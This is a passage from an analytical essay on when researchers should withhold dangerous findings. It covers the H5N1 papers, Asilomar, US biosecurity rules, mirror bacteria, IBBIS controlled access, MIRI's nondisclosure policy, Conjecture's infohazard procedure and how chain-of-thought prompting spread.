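The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. Its members read for two hours and then questioned the researchers. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told them that export controls and freedom-of-information laws in other countries ruled out selective release in the near future. The board therefore had to recommend either publishing each paper in full or not publishing it at all. It voted to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper, unanimously, and Fouchier's, by 12 to 6, once some scientific points were clarified in the latter.

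The majority concluded that the papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Before Geneva, many people had not understood that the infected ferrets did not necessarily die. The minority read the same revised manuscript, but to them Fouchier's viruses seemed as dangerous as the natural strain, and his data were "immediately and directly enabling". David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said he had seen no new data to change his mind. Kawaoka's paper worried the board less because he had put a single H5N1 gene into a milder virus.

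The board received new information and lost its preferred option at the same meeting, so the vote does not show which mattered more. Keim said that even the 12 members in the majority were uneasy about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. He and several colleagues still thought controlled access would have been best, and both the majority and the minority called for a system to provide it.

Some people also doubted the board's independence. Osterholm complained that the presentations had been one-sided and designed to favour publication. NIH ran the board, had funded the experiments and funded many of the board's members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending NIH, though he said he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

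After the board approved Fouchier's paper, the Dutch government still required him to get an export licence, because it considered sending the manuscript to an American journal an export of sensitive technology. This was the only binding control on publication during the months of debate about biosecurity. The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* reported that he was prepared to submit the paper without a licence. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

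Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm. That is reassuring, but the board feared an unlikely catastrophe, and 14 years without one don't rule out a small chance that it could happen.

### Asilomar restricted experiments

The board called the dispute "another Asilomar-type moment". In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that the most dangerous experiments should wait, but that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. NIH turned their recommendations into rules for its grant holders in 1976.

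Nobody at Asilomar tried to keep the science secret. Berg's group had published its concerns in journals, and reporters attended the meeting. Openness made sense because the participants were mainly worried that an organism might escape by accident. A published method could cause an accident only if somebody carried it out, and in 1975 few people could do so outside laboratories that would probably follow the rules. The participants largely set aside deliberate misuse, which was the board's greatest fear in 2011.

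Flu researchers followed the Asilomar model more closely than the board did. Board members had discussed a pause in communicating such results, but in January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced a 60-day pause in the experiments themselves. That pause could prevent new dangerous results, but it didn't affect the two papers already submitted to journals.

### American rules since 2012

On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the US government issued a policy on what it called dual-use research of concern. Agencies had to check whether any project they funded involved one of 15 pathogens and toxins and might have one of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily. If a project was risky, the agency and the researchers would agree on changes to the experiment or on how to communicate the results. If this was not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction,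 classify the research or stop funding it. Agencies still had no way to limit what was published that was stronger than a voluntary request but weaker than classification. Keim objected that the policy did not require review by disinterested parties, since scientists may struggle to judge the risks of work that benefits their careers.

A 2014 policy made universities and other institutions responsible for their own reviews. That October the government paused funding for some experiments on flu and two coronaviruses. It ended the pause in 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals before the department funded them. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the system, the panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

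A 2024 policy merged these rules and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. The science office missed its deadline by more than ten months.

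The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The seven ways are nearly the same as in 2012, but the policy now covers any agent instead of a fixed list. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal qualifies, and an independent body reviews borderline proposals. After a violation, a researcher or institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy explicitly lists an information hazard among the possible harms to society, so reviewers can consider the spread of knowledge before an experiment begins.

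Its provisions on publication are much weaker. Journals "should consider" setting up reviews for risky papers. A grant may carry conditions about information, such as a requirement to warn the publisher before submitting a manuscript, and institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. The government's summary adds that the policy is not meant to hinder the publication of basic or applied research.

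At the end of 2026, the policy is only partly in effect. In a late-July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH told researchers that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it issued its own requirements, which were due by mid-November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still described the projects as paused. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The ban does not cover privately funded research, although the government is considering ways to include it.

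Microbiologists have criticised the policy for stopping too much research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which warned that the broad definitions would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Stopping an experiment before it starts avoids the dilemma of 2012, but it also prevents people from learning what the experiment would have shown.

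The White House added a control on materials on 5 November. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that check every order of 50 or more genetic letters for dangerous sequences. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover private buyers.

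| Rule | Stage at which it acts | Power over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asilomar recommendations, 1975 | Experiment | None |
| US dual-use policy, 2012 | Funding and experiment | Can request voluntary redaction, or classify the work |
| Dutch export controls, as applied in 2012 | Publication | Can require a licence |
| US review panel, 2017 | Funding | None directly |
| US high-risk research policy, 2026 | Funding and experiment | Can attach conditions to grants, but only advises journals |
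| US DNA-order policy, 2026 | Purchase of materials | None |

Most of these rules depend on the researcher needing a funder or supplier. An alignment researcher with an idea about agent memory may need neither a grant nor any special material, so she could be ready to publish before anyone has reviewed her work.

### Warning people before anyone can build it

In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same versions of the main ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions. *Confronting risks of mirror life* argued that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it, so it could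 spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so. They did not ask for a ban on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" was published with a technical report of about 300 pages, and such a detailed explanation of a danger may interest someone who wants to do harm. But the article estimated that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances, so a malicious reader could do little with the warning in the near term, while researchers and funders could act on it at once. Some scientists, including Adamala, had already been working towards mirror cells and had discussed the goal openly, so silence would not have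 hidden the idea and might have let the work continue.

Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, co-wrote the mirror bacteria paper. His two positions are consistent, because Fouchier's experiment was already finished in 2012 and the disputed pages explained how to repeat it. When Relman and his coauthors told people what to avoid, they had no working recipe to withhold.

Funders have since taken up the concern. The US policy of July 2026 lists creating mirror organisms as an example of making an agent more harmful. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, also lists work towards them in its *Statement on research with potential misuse risk*. It is too early to know whether this will hold for a decade, particularly in privately funded research.

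The mirror bacteria warning is encouraging for someone worried about a future AI design only if the same conditions apply: the idea is already in circulation, the lead time is long, and there is a recognisable step that people can agree not to take. A new memory scheme for agents that a programmer could build in a week fails the second condition, and perhaps the other two.

### Giving the details only to people who need them

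During the H5N1 dispute, one proposal in *The fight over flu* would have had an international body, ideally WHO, decide who could see the full papers. Approved experts might read them only on a screen, and a database would record who had seen what and how they used it. Nobody built this system in time, but a much narrower version now exists.

In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. DNA suppliers use software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. The Microsoft-led team used AI to redesign harmful proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but their structures would probably stay the same, and found that the software often missed them. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. Before publishing, they informed suppliers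 and US officials and helped the software developers prepare improvements. The upgraded software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences judged most likely to work.

Other researchers needed the data to test and improve screening, but an attacker could use it to look for sequences that screening misses. The paper therefore described the problem and the results openly, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva, took charge of the sensitive data and code. This material falls into tiers by hazard, from fairly harmless summaries to the software that produced the sequences.

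Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Biosecurity experts then judge whether the applicant is a legitimate researcher and whether the proposed work is relevant. Before receiving anything, approved applicants sign an agreement that is suited to the material and includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material more widely if the danger falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided money to keep the service going.

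This resolves most of the questions that the Geneva meeting could not. It has an organisation in charge, a process for deciding and a stable source of funds. The researchers also arranged it before the paper came out, and the people who need the data are mainly a small group of specialists in DNA screening. Fouchier's data were meant for flu laboratories in many countries, some of whose governments would have resented having to apply. The hardest question from 2012 remains, because a signed promise makes a leak less likely but cannot undo one.

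IBBIS can restrict access to sequences and code because readers can understand the published findings without them. AI companies have made a similar separation when releasing a model in stages. But with many AGI design ideas, a summary detailed enough for a reviewer to judge an application might already reveal the idea.

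## MIRI's decision to keep its research private, 2018

MIRI, the alignment organisation that commissioned the study of Szilard, released very few summaries of its research, which avoided the problem of summaries revealing too much. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new results private, and it described the work only in broad themes. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first to break in this way with computer scientists' tradition of openness. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because other researchers could learn from its consequences. Hardly anyone outside MIRI has seen the research, which has limited how much they could learn.

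### Research meant to reduce confusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. In the announcement, Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, called its aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. As an example, he said that the best mathematicians of 1700 could not make sense of the fact that infinity plus eight is still infinity, but a student today can by learning concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

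MIRI's own example was logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. Such a reasoner must assign a probability of 0 or 1 to the claim that some extremely distant digit of pi is a 7, because the digit is already fixed. But nobody has calculated that digit, and one in ten seems the sensible probability.

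A logical inductor gives answers like this and revises them as it proves more theorems. Its probabilities can be read as prices for tickets that pay a dollar if a statement is true. These prices must not allow any betting strategy that a computer can run efficiently to win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. If the price of tickets on sevens stayed at 50 cents, a strategy that kept selling them to the inductor would profit without limit, so the price has to settle near 10 cents.

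Soares valued the theory because a few years earlier nobody could have written down any account of how such reasoning should work. It was of no practical use to engineers, but MIRI's staff still checked that it "wasn't dangerous" before they released it.

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research, in which engineers wrote software to test the researchers' intuitions. One goal was a new foundation for optimisation that could replace gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that engineers use to train neural networks. MIRI wanted a replacement that would work as widely as gradient descent and be easier to understand and align, though it did not expect it to be faster. AI companies would have been interested in such a method, so MIRI had more reason to worry about this work than about logical induction.

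### The policy and the reasons for it

MIRI called the new policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually decide to release a result because it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so.

MIRI kept its research private mainly because nobody could predict what an insight might lead to. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. The first was interval arithmetic, which handles the rounding errors that build up in computer calculations by keeping a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. If one number lies between 2 and 3 and another between 4 and 5, their sum lies between 6 and 8. This shows the user how wrong the answer could be but doesn't make the calculation faster, so discovering it carries no risk of speeding up the training of neural networks. If MIRI's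 insights turned out to be like this, it should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

Probability and statistics, by contrast, were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. Yet probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph on its own, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. An alignment insight of this kind might open a path to more powerful AI five or ten years later. Soares thought that MIRI could not know in advance which kind of insight it would find, and that this called for caution and possibly very long delays.

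This argument applies to almost all basic research, since almost any of it might prove useful in unforeseen ways. A researcher who took the argument literally could never clear anything for publication. Probability theory also led to insurance and medical trials, and keeping it private would have delayed those too.

Soares conceded that the danger is smaller if AGI is close. If existing methods are nearly sufficient, a new theory has little time to change how people build AI. MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. Bostrom had suggested the reverse, that openness does little harm while advanced AI is far off. Both can be right because they had different information in mind. Engineering tricks spread quickly whatever one researcher does, but a deep theory may take a decade to help anyone build anything. By this reasoning, the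 case for hiding abstract theory is weaker at the end of 2026 than it was in 2018, but this does not hold for an idea that works on today's language models, such as the memory scheme.

A second reason was that secrecy helped researchers think more freely. Many of them, including Soares, had noticed that they flinched away from ideas whose effect on AI capabilities they had not yet considered. Considering it took effort, so they usually had not done so. At MIRI retreats where everyone understood that nothing would be shared, researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions. Soares explained that people who plan to publish everything in effect look only for ideas that are certainly safe to share, and miss the much larger number that are only probably safe, which may include the ones they most need. Under the new policy, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues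 first and worry about its dangers only if somebody wanted to publish it.

This self-censorship argument seems right. The researcher with the memory scheme may well think better if she has not promised to post whatever she comes up with. But the evidence is informal. The researchers were judging their own productivity, which may also have improved because a retreat frees people from visitors and email. Self-censorship also depends on a prior belief that abstract ideas may be dangerous, and MIRI encouraged its staff to be cautious in this way. A researcher without that belief would gain less from the policy, and one who has it might gain nearly as much from a private notebook and a rule to wait a month before publishing.

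Soares also argued that outsiders would lose little. Michael Faraday recorded his understanding of electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations, and Soares thought most AI researchers could likewise wait until MIRI's ideas were clearer. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood their purpose. However, Maxwell could write his equations only because he had read Faraday. If Faraday had kept his work private, Maxwell would not have seen it, and Faraday could not have known in advance that Maxwell was the person to show it to.

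Finally, since publication is irreversible, waiting would let MIRI decide later whether to share a finding with everyone or only with other safety groups that kept secrets. Soares admitted that the option to publish later loses value over time. The later MIRI released a finding, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to have wasted effort rediscovering it.

### The costs MIRI expected

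MIRI acknowledged several drawbacks in the announcement. With less of its work public, it would find it harder to attract researchers and to learn who worked well with its staff. It would get less scientific feedback from visitors and outside researchers, and would help them less in return. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also take time and strain relationships. MIRI planned to make up for some of the recruitment losses, partly through workshops for programmers, and was not very worried about slowing down outsiders. It expected most of the other drawbacks to apply in full.

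These costs had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money, and it felt less need to interest people in AI safety because many other groups were trying to do that. Soares predicted that, on the whole, the policy would speed up MIRI's research significantly.

The policy allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, and MIRI agreed that his research would stay public by default. He was studying how a trained AI system might end up pursuing a goal other than the one its developers trained it for, and he wanted to work with researchers at other organisations. He would still check each result for possible harm before publishing. One commenter on his announcement explained that a project should be made public without any bureaucracy if everybody working on it thought it obviously should be. The aim was to protect researchers from pressure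 to decide too early. Another commenter warned readers not to accept secrets lightly, because people who hold even one may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders at all.

Hubinger's exception worked because his whole agenda was suitable for publication. In its announcement, MIRI said less about how to handle a project that contains one dangerous idea and twenty harmless ones. Conjecture later wrote a graded policy that covered such projects more explicitly.

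### What became of the private research

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and supporting research on a smaller scale. In early 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought that alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, and the public had been more receptive to its warnings than MIRI had expected. That year it also closed its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making.

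The failure is weak evidence against secrecy, because MIRI had called the research speculative from the start and most attempts to replace gradient descent would presumably fail even if the research were public. It is also hard to credit the policy with preventing harm, because only people who have seen the work can say whether it contained ideas that would make AI more powerful. A method may contain such ideas even if it does not solve alignment.

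Outsiders can see from MIRI's pre-2017 publications that it was capable of original work, and they know from MIRI's own statement that the private programme did not produce the result it hoped for. They cannot check whether the secrecy was necessary or whether an outside critic would have spotted the trouble sooner. They also cannot learn from the details of the failure, though doing so might have saved another group from trying the same thing. Breit had promised that the physicists' withheld papers would eventually appear, but MIRI set no date in its announcement for releasing old work.

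Staff could say little about their work. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris said he mostly worked on undisclosed technical research involving "various kinds of math". When the MIRI employee Duncan Sabien later defended the organisation's record in a personal capacity, he called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". Readers can judge his claim because much of that team's best-known work, including logical induction, is public.

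In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader suggested, as a partial remedy, that MIRI state the general type of each project too dangerous to describe, the hours spent on it and whether it was still active. A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the reason MIRI published no complete list of outputs. The employee said MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things without justifying each one, and looked for donors who accepted this. That fairly describes how MIRI raises money, but it does not answer the suggestion. An hour count reveals almost nothing about an algorithm, and it would help donors see how much secret work there was.

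Another defence is that outsiders do not need to judge. One commenter made this argument in a discussion of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a dialogue about working at MIRI in 2022 and 2023. The commenter argued that the people with a stake in the matter are those deciding whether to join, and that they can rely on MIRI's public writing and on friends who know its staff. The commenter had also heard that the confidentiality rules were "fairly paralyzing" for some people. This account is second-hand, but it describes the opposite of the freedom Soares had expected from the policy.

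### What former researchers said

Demski, who later proposed the anti-slop research, wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) after the Agent Foundations team closed. He said that he felt somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. He thought that secret research was significantly slower because it lacked the feedback that public research gets, though he knew that some people at MIRI disagreed. He also found it hard to see how the work would ever affect the world. The idea had always been that if MIRI came up with something good enough, something would happen, but it was unclear to him what. He planned to work more openly, but still believed that some research, roughly the dangerous work on AI capabilities, should stay secret.

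Demski's view counts for more than an outsider's because he had tried both ways of working. Still, he and Soares were each comparing what happened with what they imagined would have happened otherwise. They may both be right about different stages of research. Privacy could help people come up with ideas in the first week but hold them back in the second year, when they need someone to tell them the ideas don't work.

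Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, gave the most critical account in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021; CFAR is a closely connected training organisation). She had left more than a year before the announcement, so she describes the secrecy that preceded the formal policy. She recalled that MIRI became very secretive once its leaders began to expect AGI sooner, and that she learned almost nothing about many of her colleagues' projects. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone on a secret project might then have to admit it. Instead, they were to go to an executive, who would connect people with similar interests. Colleagues also discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, saying that discussing the question openly would make AGI arrive sooner.

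Taylor's *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) argued that MIRI had put secrecy ahead of making progress at a decent pace. Staff had urged her to think hard about the harm that publishing could do, but not about the good it could do or the harm of concealment. Her most serious objection was that secrecy shielded MIRI's rules from criticism. MIRI justified the rules by the danger of certain information, but nobody could assess that danger without the information, so researchers and donors had to take the leaders' word for it. Taylor had a psychotic episode a few months after leaving, and she believes that being unable to discuss frightening ideas from her work contributed to it. Other people who knew her circumstances emphasised different causes, and their posts do not settle what caused it. But MIRI's list did not include isolation, which is a plausible harm of secrecy.

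Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood him on several points. In the comments under *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, he described many of her claims as "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He recalled that the rule about colleagues' projects came from the researchers, several of whom wanted to do closed work. They argued at length about whether each project could set its own limits, or whether naming the members of one project would expose the others. He said he had told people to come to him if they were having trouble, so that they would stop debating privacy and return to their research.

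Replying to Soares, Taylor accepted that the motive might have come from other researchers. But she remembered hearing the rule announced from above at a meeting, and she had objected strongly enough that MIRI may have changed it. The two accounts are compatible, because a few researchers could have asked for privacy and their colleagues could have experienced the result as an order.

Other commenters debated whether the rule made sense. One pointed out that people with government security clearances routinely cannot tell colleagues what they do. Taylor answered that the rule hid only who was working on a secret project, and that knowing this would not help anyone work out anything useful about AI. Her alternative was to let people say that they had a secret project without saying which. This seems better for a small organisation whose members have good reason to trust one another. The government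 comparison shows that such rules are common, but an intelligence agency expects foreign spies to try to piece its projects together, and it can tolerate two teams unknowingly doing the same work.

Taylor also doubted that MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, and noted that it had published far fewer good papers since 2017. She admitted that disillusionment might have influenced her view. A policy of not publishing would lead to fewer papers regardless of their quality, so the drop is not evidence of how good the withheld research was.

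### From private research to legal limits

MIRI could keep only its own ideas private. Soares has since encouraged interpretability researchers elsewhere to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance AI capabilities, but he cannot require them to. MIRI now wants governments to set limits for everyone. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, enforced by international agreement. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

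Limits on computing power lead naturally to limits on research. Suppose an agreement caps the computation anyone may use to train an AI system, and somebody then publishes a method that needs only a tenth as much. Every developer can now build, within the cap, a system that would previously have required ten times the permitted computation. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argued that publishing research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques should be illegal. A draft agreement that MIRI's technical governance team released later that year would restrict the scale of training and prohibit research that advances towards AGI or makes the agreement harder to verify.

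Such a law would apply to every researcher, including the most optimistic, whereas MIRI's policy applied only to MIRI, and the unilateralist's curse means that one organisation's restraint does little. But a law would be much less flexible than MIRI's policy was in 2018, when MIRI could exempt Hubinger after a conversation. Papers whose stated purpose is to make training cheaper would be easy to classify, but alignment theory would be much harder. A regulator would have to decide whether a new idea was more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and MIRI had adopted its policy because it did not think anyone could tell in advance.

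## Conjecture's written secrecy policy and chain-of-thought prompting

Conjecture, a London alignment company, did not claim to know in advance which ideas should stay private either, but it wrote down who would decide and how. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in March 2022. Its strict secrecy rules were unexpected because most of its early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built large language models and gave them away. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (July 2022) covers only the harm of the company's information making AI more powerful and so bringing AGI closer, and excludes harms such as bad publicity. Anthropic also reviews its research internally before publishing, but Conjecture put its whole procedure online, where outsiders could criticize it in detail.

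The policy gives five examples of what not to leak. Three are code that trains neural networks faster, a technique that does so, and a theory that leads to such a technique. The other two are the facts that Conjecture uses, or is merely interested in, a technique that is already public. Revealing either would draw attention to the technique, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

Conjecture also worried that its size made leaks more likely. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. It is 74% if each has a 99% chance, and 4% if each has a 90% chance. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but the weak point is the least discreet person rather than the most optimistic one. Conjecture concluded that it should keep secrets from most of its staff.

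### The three labels

Every project at Conjecture was to carry one of three labels.

| Label | Who may know | What it takes to loosen the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret | Only people named on a written list, which can include outsiders | To make it private, every project member and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation | To make it public, every project member must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
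| Public | Anyone | Already fully open, and Conjecture assumed it could never take the information back |

Conjecture preferred to label whole projects because it found individual ideas very hard to track. It told staff to use the private label sparingly, since nobody can say exactly who belongs to "the alignment community". One coordinator, Leahy, had access to every secret and private project, so he could see what the whole company was working on.

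Suppose the researcher with the memory scheme worked at Conjecture. Because the scheme would also make agents more capable, she asks Leahy to make the project secret. He has to accept unless he can give a good reason to wait. Even without her request, the policy says that any project that could "conceivably" advance AI capabilities should start out secret.

The two of them then settle what the project covers, where information about it already exists, who knows about it and who should, and which label to give it. She has a page of notes in a shared folder and has told two colleagues about it over lunch. The notes move to a restricted folder, and the colleagues' names go into an access document, which lists everyone who knows the secret.

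The access document also has a short list of approved facts that members may share more widely. Hers might include the fact that the team is testing whether written records make agents easier to supervise. Everyone who knows the secret has to agree to each entry. Approved facts are still private, so she can mention them to the groups allowed to hear them but can't post them on a forum.

She now wants an engineer to build the scheme. As project leader, she considers the request and tells the other members, any of whom can object. Leahy settles objections. He can also veto the engineer when nobody objects, but he is supposed to do so only if he knows something the others don't. Once the engineer joins, they mostly talk in person because the policy discourages putting secrets in writing.

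Suppose a Conjecture researcher with a secret project meets someone at a conference who has a similar idea and is flying home that evening. Conjecture's guidance was that time pressure did not change the rules. She could not discuss her project, but she could ask how far the other person had got, which would help her judge how long her secret was likely to last. If she was unsure whether a detail was covered, she was to ask Leahy and treat it as secret until he answered.

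If a Conjecture employee lets part of a secret design slip to a friend, she is supposed to tell Leahy before she speaks to the friend again, and she and Leahy work out what to say. Leahy also judges whether she leaked it deliberately. Conjecture's policy is to dismiss anyone who leaks deliberately, including executives, but the company promised to be lenient about mistakes in the policy's first months. If Leahy came under suspicion, Alfour would judge the case.

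Parts of Conjecture's policy improve on MIRI's practice. Taylor had wanted MIRI to let people say that they had a secret project without saying which, and Conjecture allowed that. Staff who were asked directly were to admit that the company had rules on secrecy and explain why. Conjecture also acknowledged that secrecy takes an emotional toll. It considered, but did not promise, giving people on secret projects some open work or a confidant who knew only the outline. In its notes, Conjecture also suggested not hiring people who have difficulty keeping secrets.

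The procedure would probably have been slow. One reader predicted that projects would finish months late because the coordinator was too busy to approve new members. Another noticed that the more people know a secret, the harder it is to reclassify it as less secret, because all of them have to agree. This gives every member a veto, and Bostrom and colleagues had warned that such vetoes would suppress harmless work.

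### The missing criteria

A reader who wanted help deciding whether an idea was dangerous called the policy "more of a process document". Apart from the five examples, it leaves that judgement largely to project leaders and the coordinator. Conjecture knew this when it posted the policy on a forum, and promised to write better guidelines for choosing labels after trying the policy for a few months. The version on its website still doesn't include them.

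Starting with secrecy postpones the judgement, but somebody still has to make it before publishing anything. The word "conceivably" covers most alignment research, by the same reasoning that led Soares to worry about probability theory. None of the four questions is about how soon somebody else would have the idea, so our researcher and Leahy could follow every step correctly and still spend a year keeping secret a design that IBM was about to publish.

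It would be unfair to expect a formula from Conjecture, since nobody else had one. But project leaders can at least investigate lead time, and the history of chain-of-thought prompting gives some sense of what they might find.

### Who discovered chain-of-thought prompting, and when

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Early large models usually failed to multiply two numbers when asked for the answer directly, but often succeeded if a prompt led them through the intermediate steps. The pseudonymous writer Gwern suggests in *NN Inner Monologue* that these models had no working memory except the text they had already produced, so a model that had to answer at once could only guess.

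Breaking a problem into easier steps also helps because errors compound. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it reaches the correct answer 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 95% of the time. Gwern estimates that getting the same improvement by enlarging the model, instead of adding a few words to the prompt, might take more than ten times the scale.

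OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, the first model for which chain-of-thought prompting worked well, at the end of May 2020. By July, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, had found that the model would do arithmetic correctly if a fictional character worked through it in dialogue. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* collects examples from anonymous users of the message board 4chan, who got answers by talking to fictional characters such as the Wise Wolf Holo, and from a Twitter user called kleptid, who posted about the technique on 17 July. Its later entries for 2020 include a user called blixt, who had GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

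Academic versions followed in 2021, when Reynolds and McDonell published a paper on programming models through prompts and Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". EleutherAI's volunteers also rediscovered the idea. In January 2022, researchers at Google named it chain-of-thought prompting and showed that a sufficiently large model would reason in steps after seeing a few worked examples. The underlying idea dates back to at least 2017, when Ling and colleagues worked on systems that explain their solutions to algebra problems.

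Paul Christiano has said that the idea appeared several times within two months of GPT-3's release. The dates fit, although some entries in the directory may not be independent discoveries, since the 4chan and Twitter users may have been reading one another. The lead time was still only a matter of weeks. That was about as short as it could have been, because Gwern found that the trick helped only very large models, so nobody could have made much use of it in 2019.

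According to one forum comment, Conjecture kept chain-of-thought prompting secret for a month or two while others found and published it, but the dates make this very unlikely. Google's paper came out about two months before Conjecture existed, and the secrecy policy, which was not retroactive, came six months after the paper. Some of the founders may have known the technique earlier through EleutherAI, which could be the source of the story, but there seems to be no first-hand account of anyone there keeping it secret.

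### Did the delay matter?

In 2023, Conjecture staff argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that chain-of-thought prompting had taken "a few years" to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, and that this "drastically slowed down progress". Once the idea was public, AI companies began training models to reason this way, and the models improved significantly. On this view, even a simple idea is worth keeping quiet, because even a temporary delay is useful.

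The gap between the AI Dungeon players and the Google paper was in fact about 18 months, and the idea of chain-of-thought prompting was public during that time. When a commenter questioned the story, Conjecture's staff replied that people had kept the idea from spreading, and cited Gwern. But Gwern says that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely, and he had highlighted it on his own website. Most researchers didn't read about it, or didn't take it seriously when it came from people playing a game.

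The commenter also doubted that the delay had slowed anything, saying that researchers at the leading companies had discussed step-by-step reasoning many times independently of AI Dungeon, and that it became popular when models became good enough to use it. Conjecture answered that Google had used the idea in PaLM, its most powerful model at the time, and that more impressive models attract more investment. Neither side had the internal company figures needed to settle the matter.

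A player who kept quiet about the trick in July 2020 would have achieved nothing, because others were finding it that same month. This supports the researcher Beren Millidge's criticism of people who claim to be guarding important ideas. A well-known researcher who tested the trick on standard benchmarks and announced the results that August might have made a difference, since the idea lacked attention. Conjecture's rule against advertising known techniques therefore fits this case better than its rules about new ones. It is also easy to follow, because people only have to refrain from promoting something.

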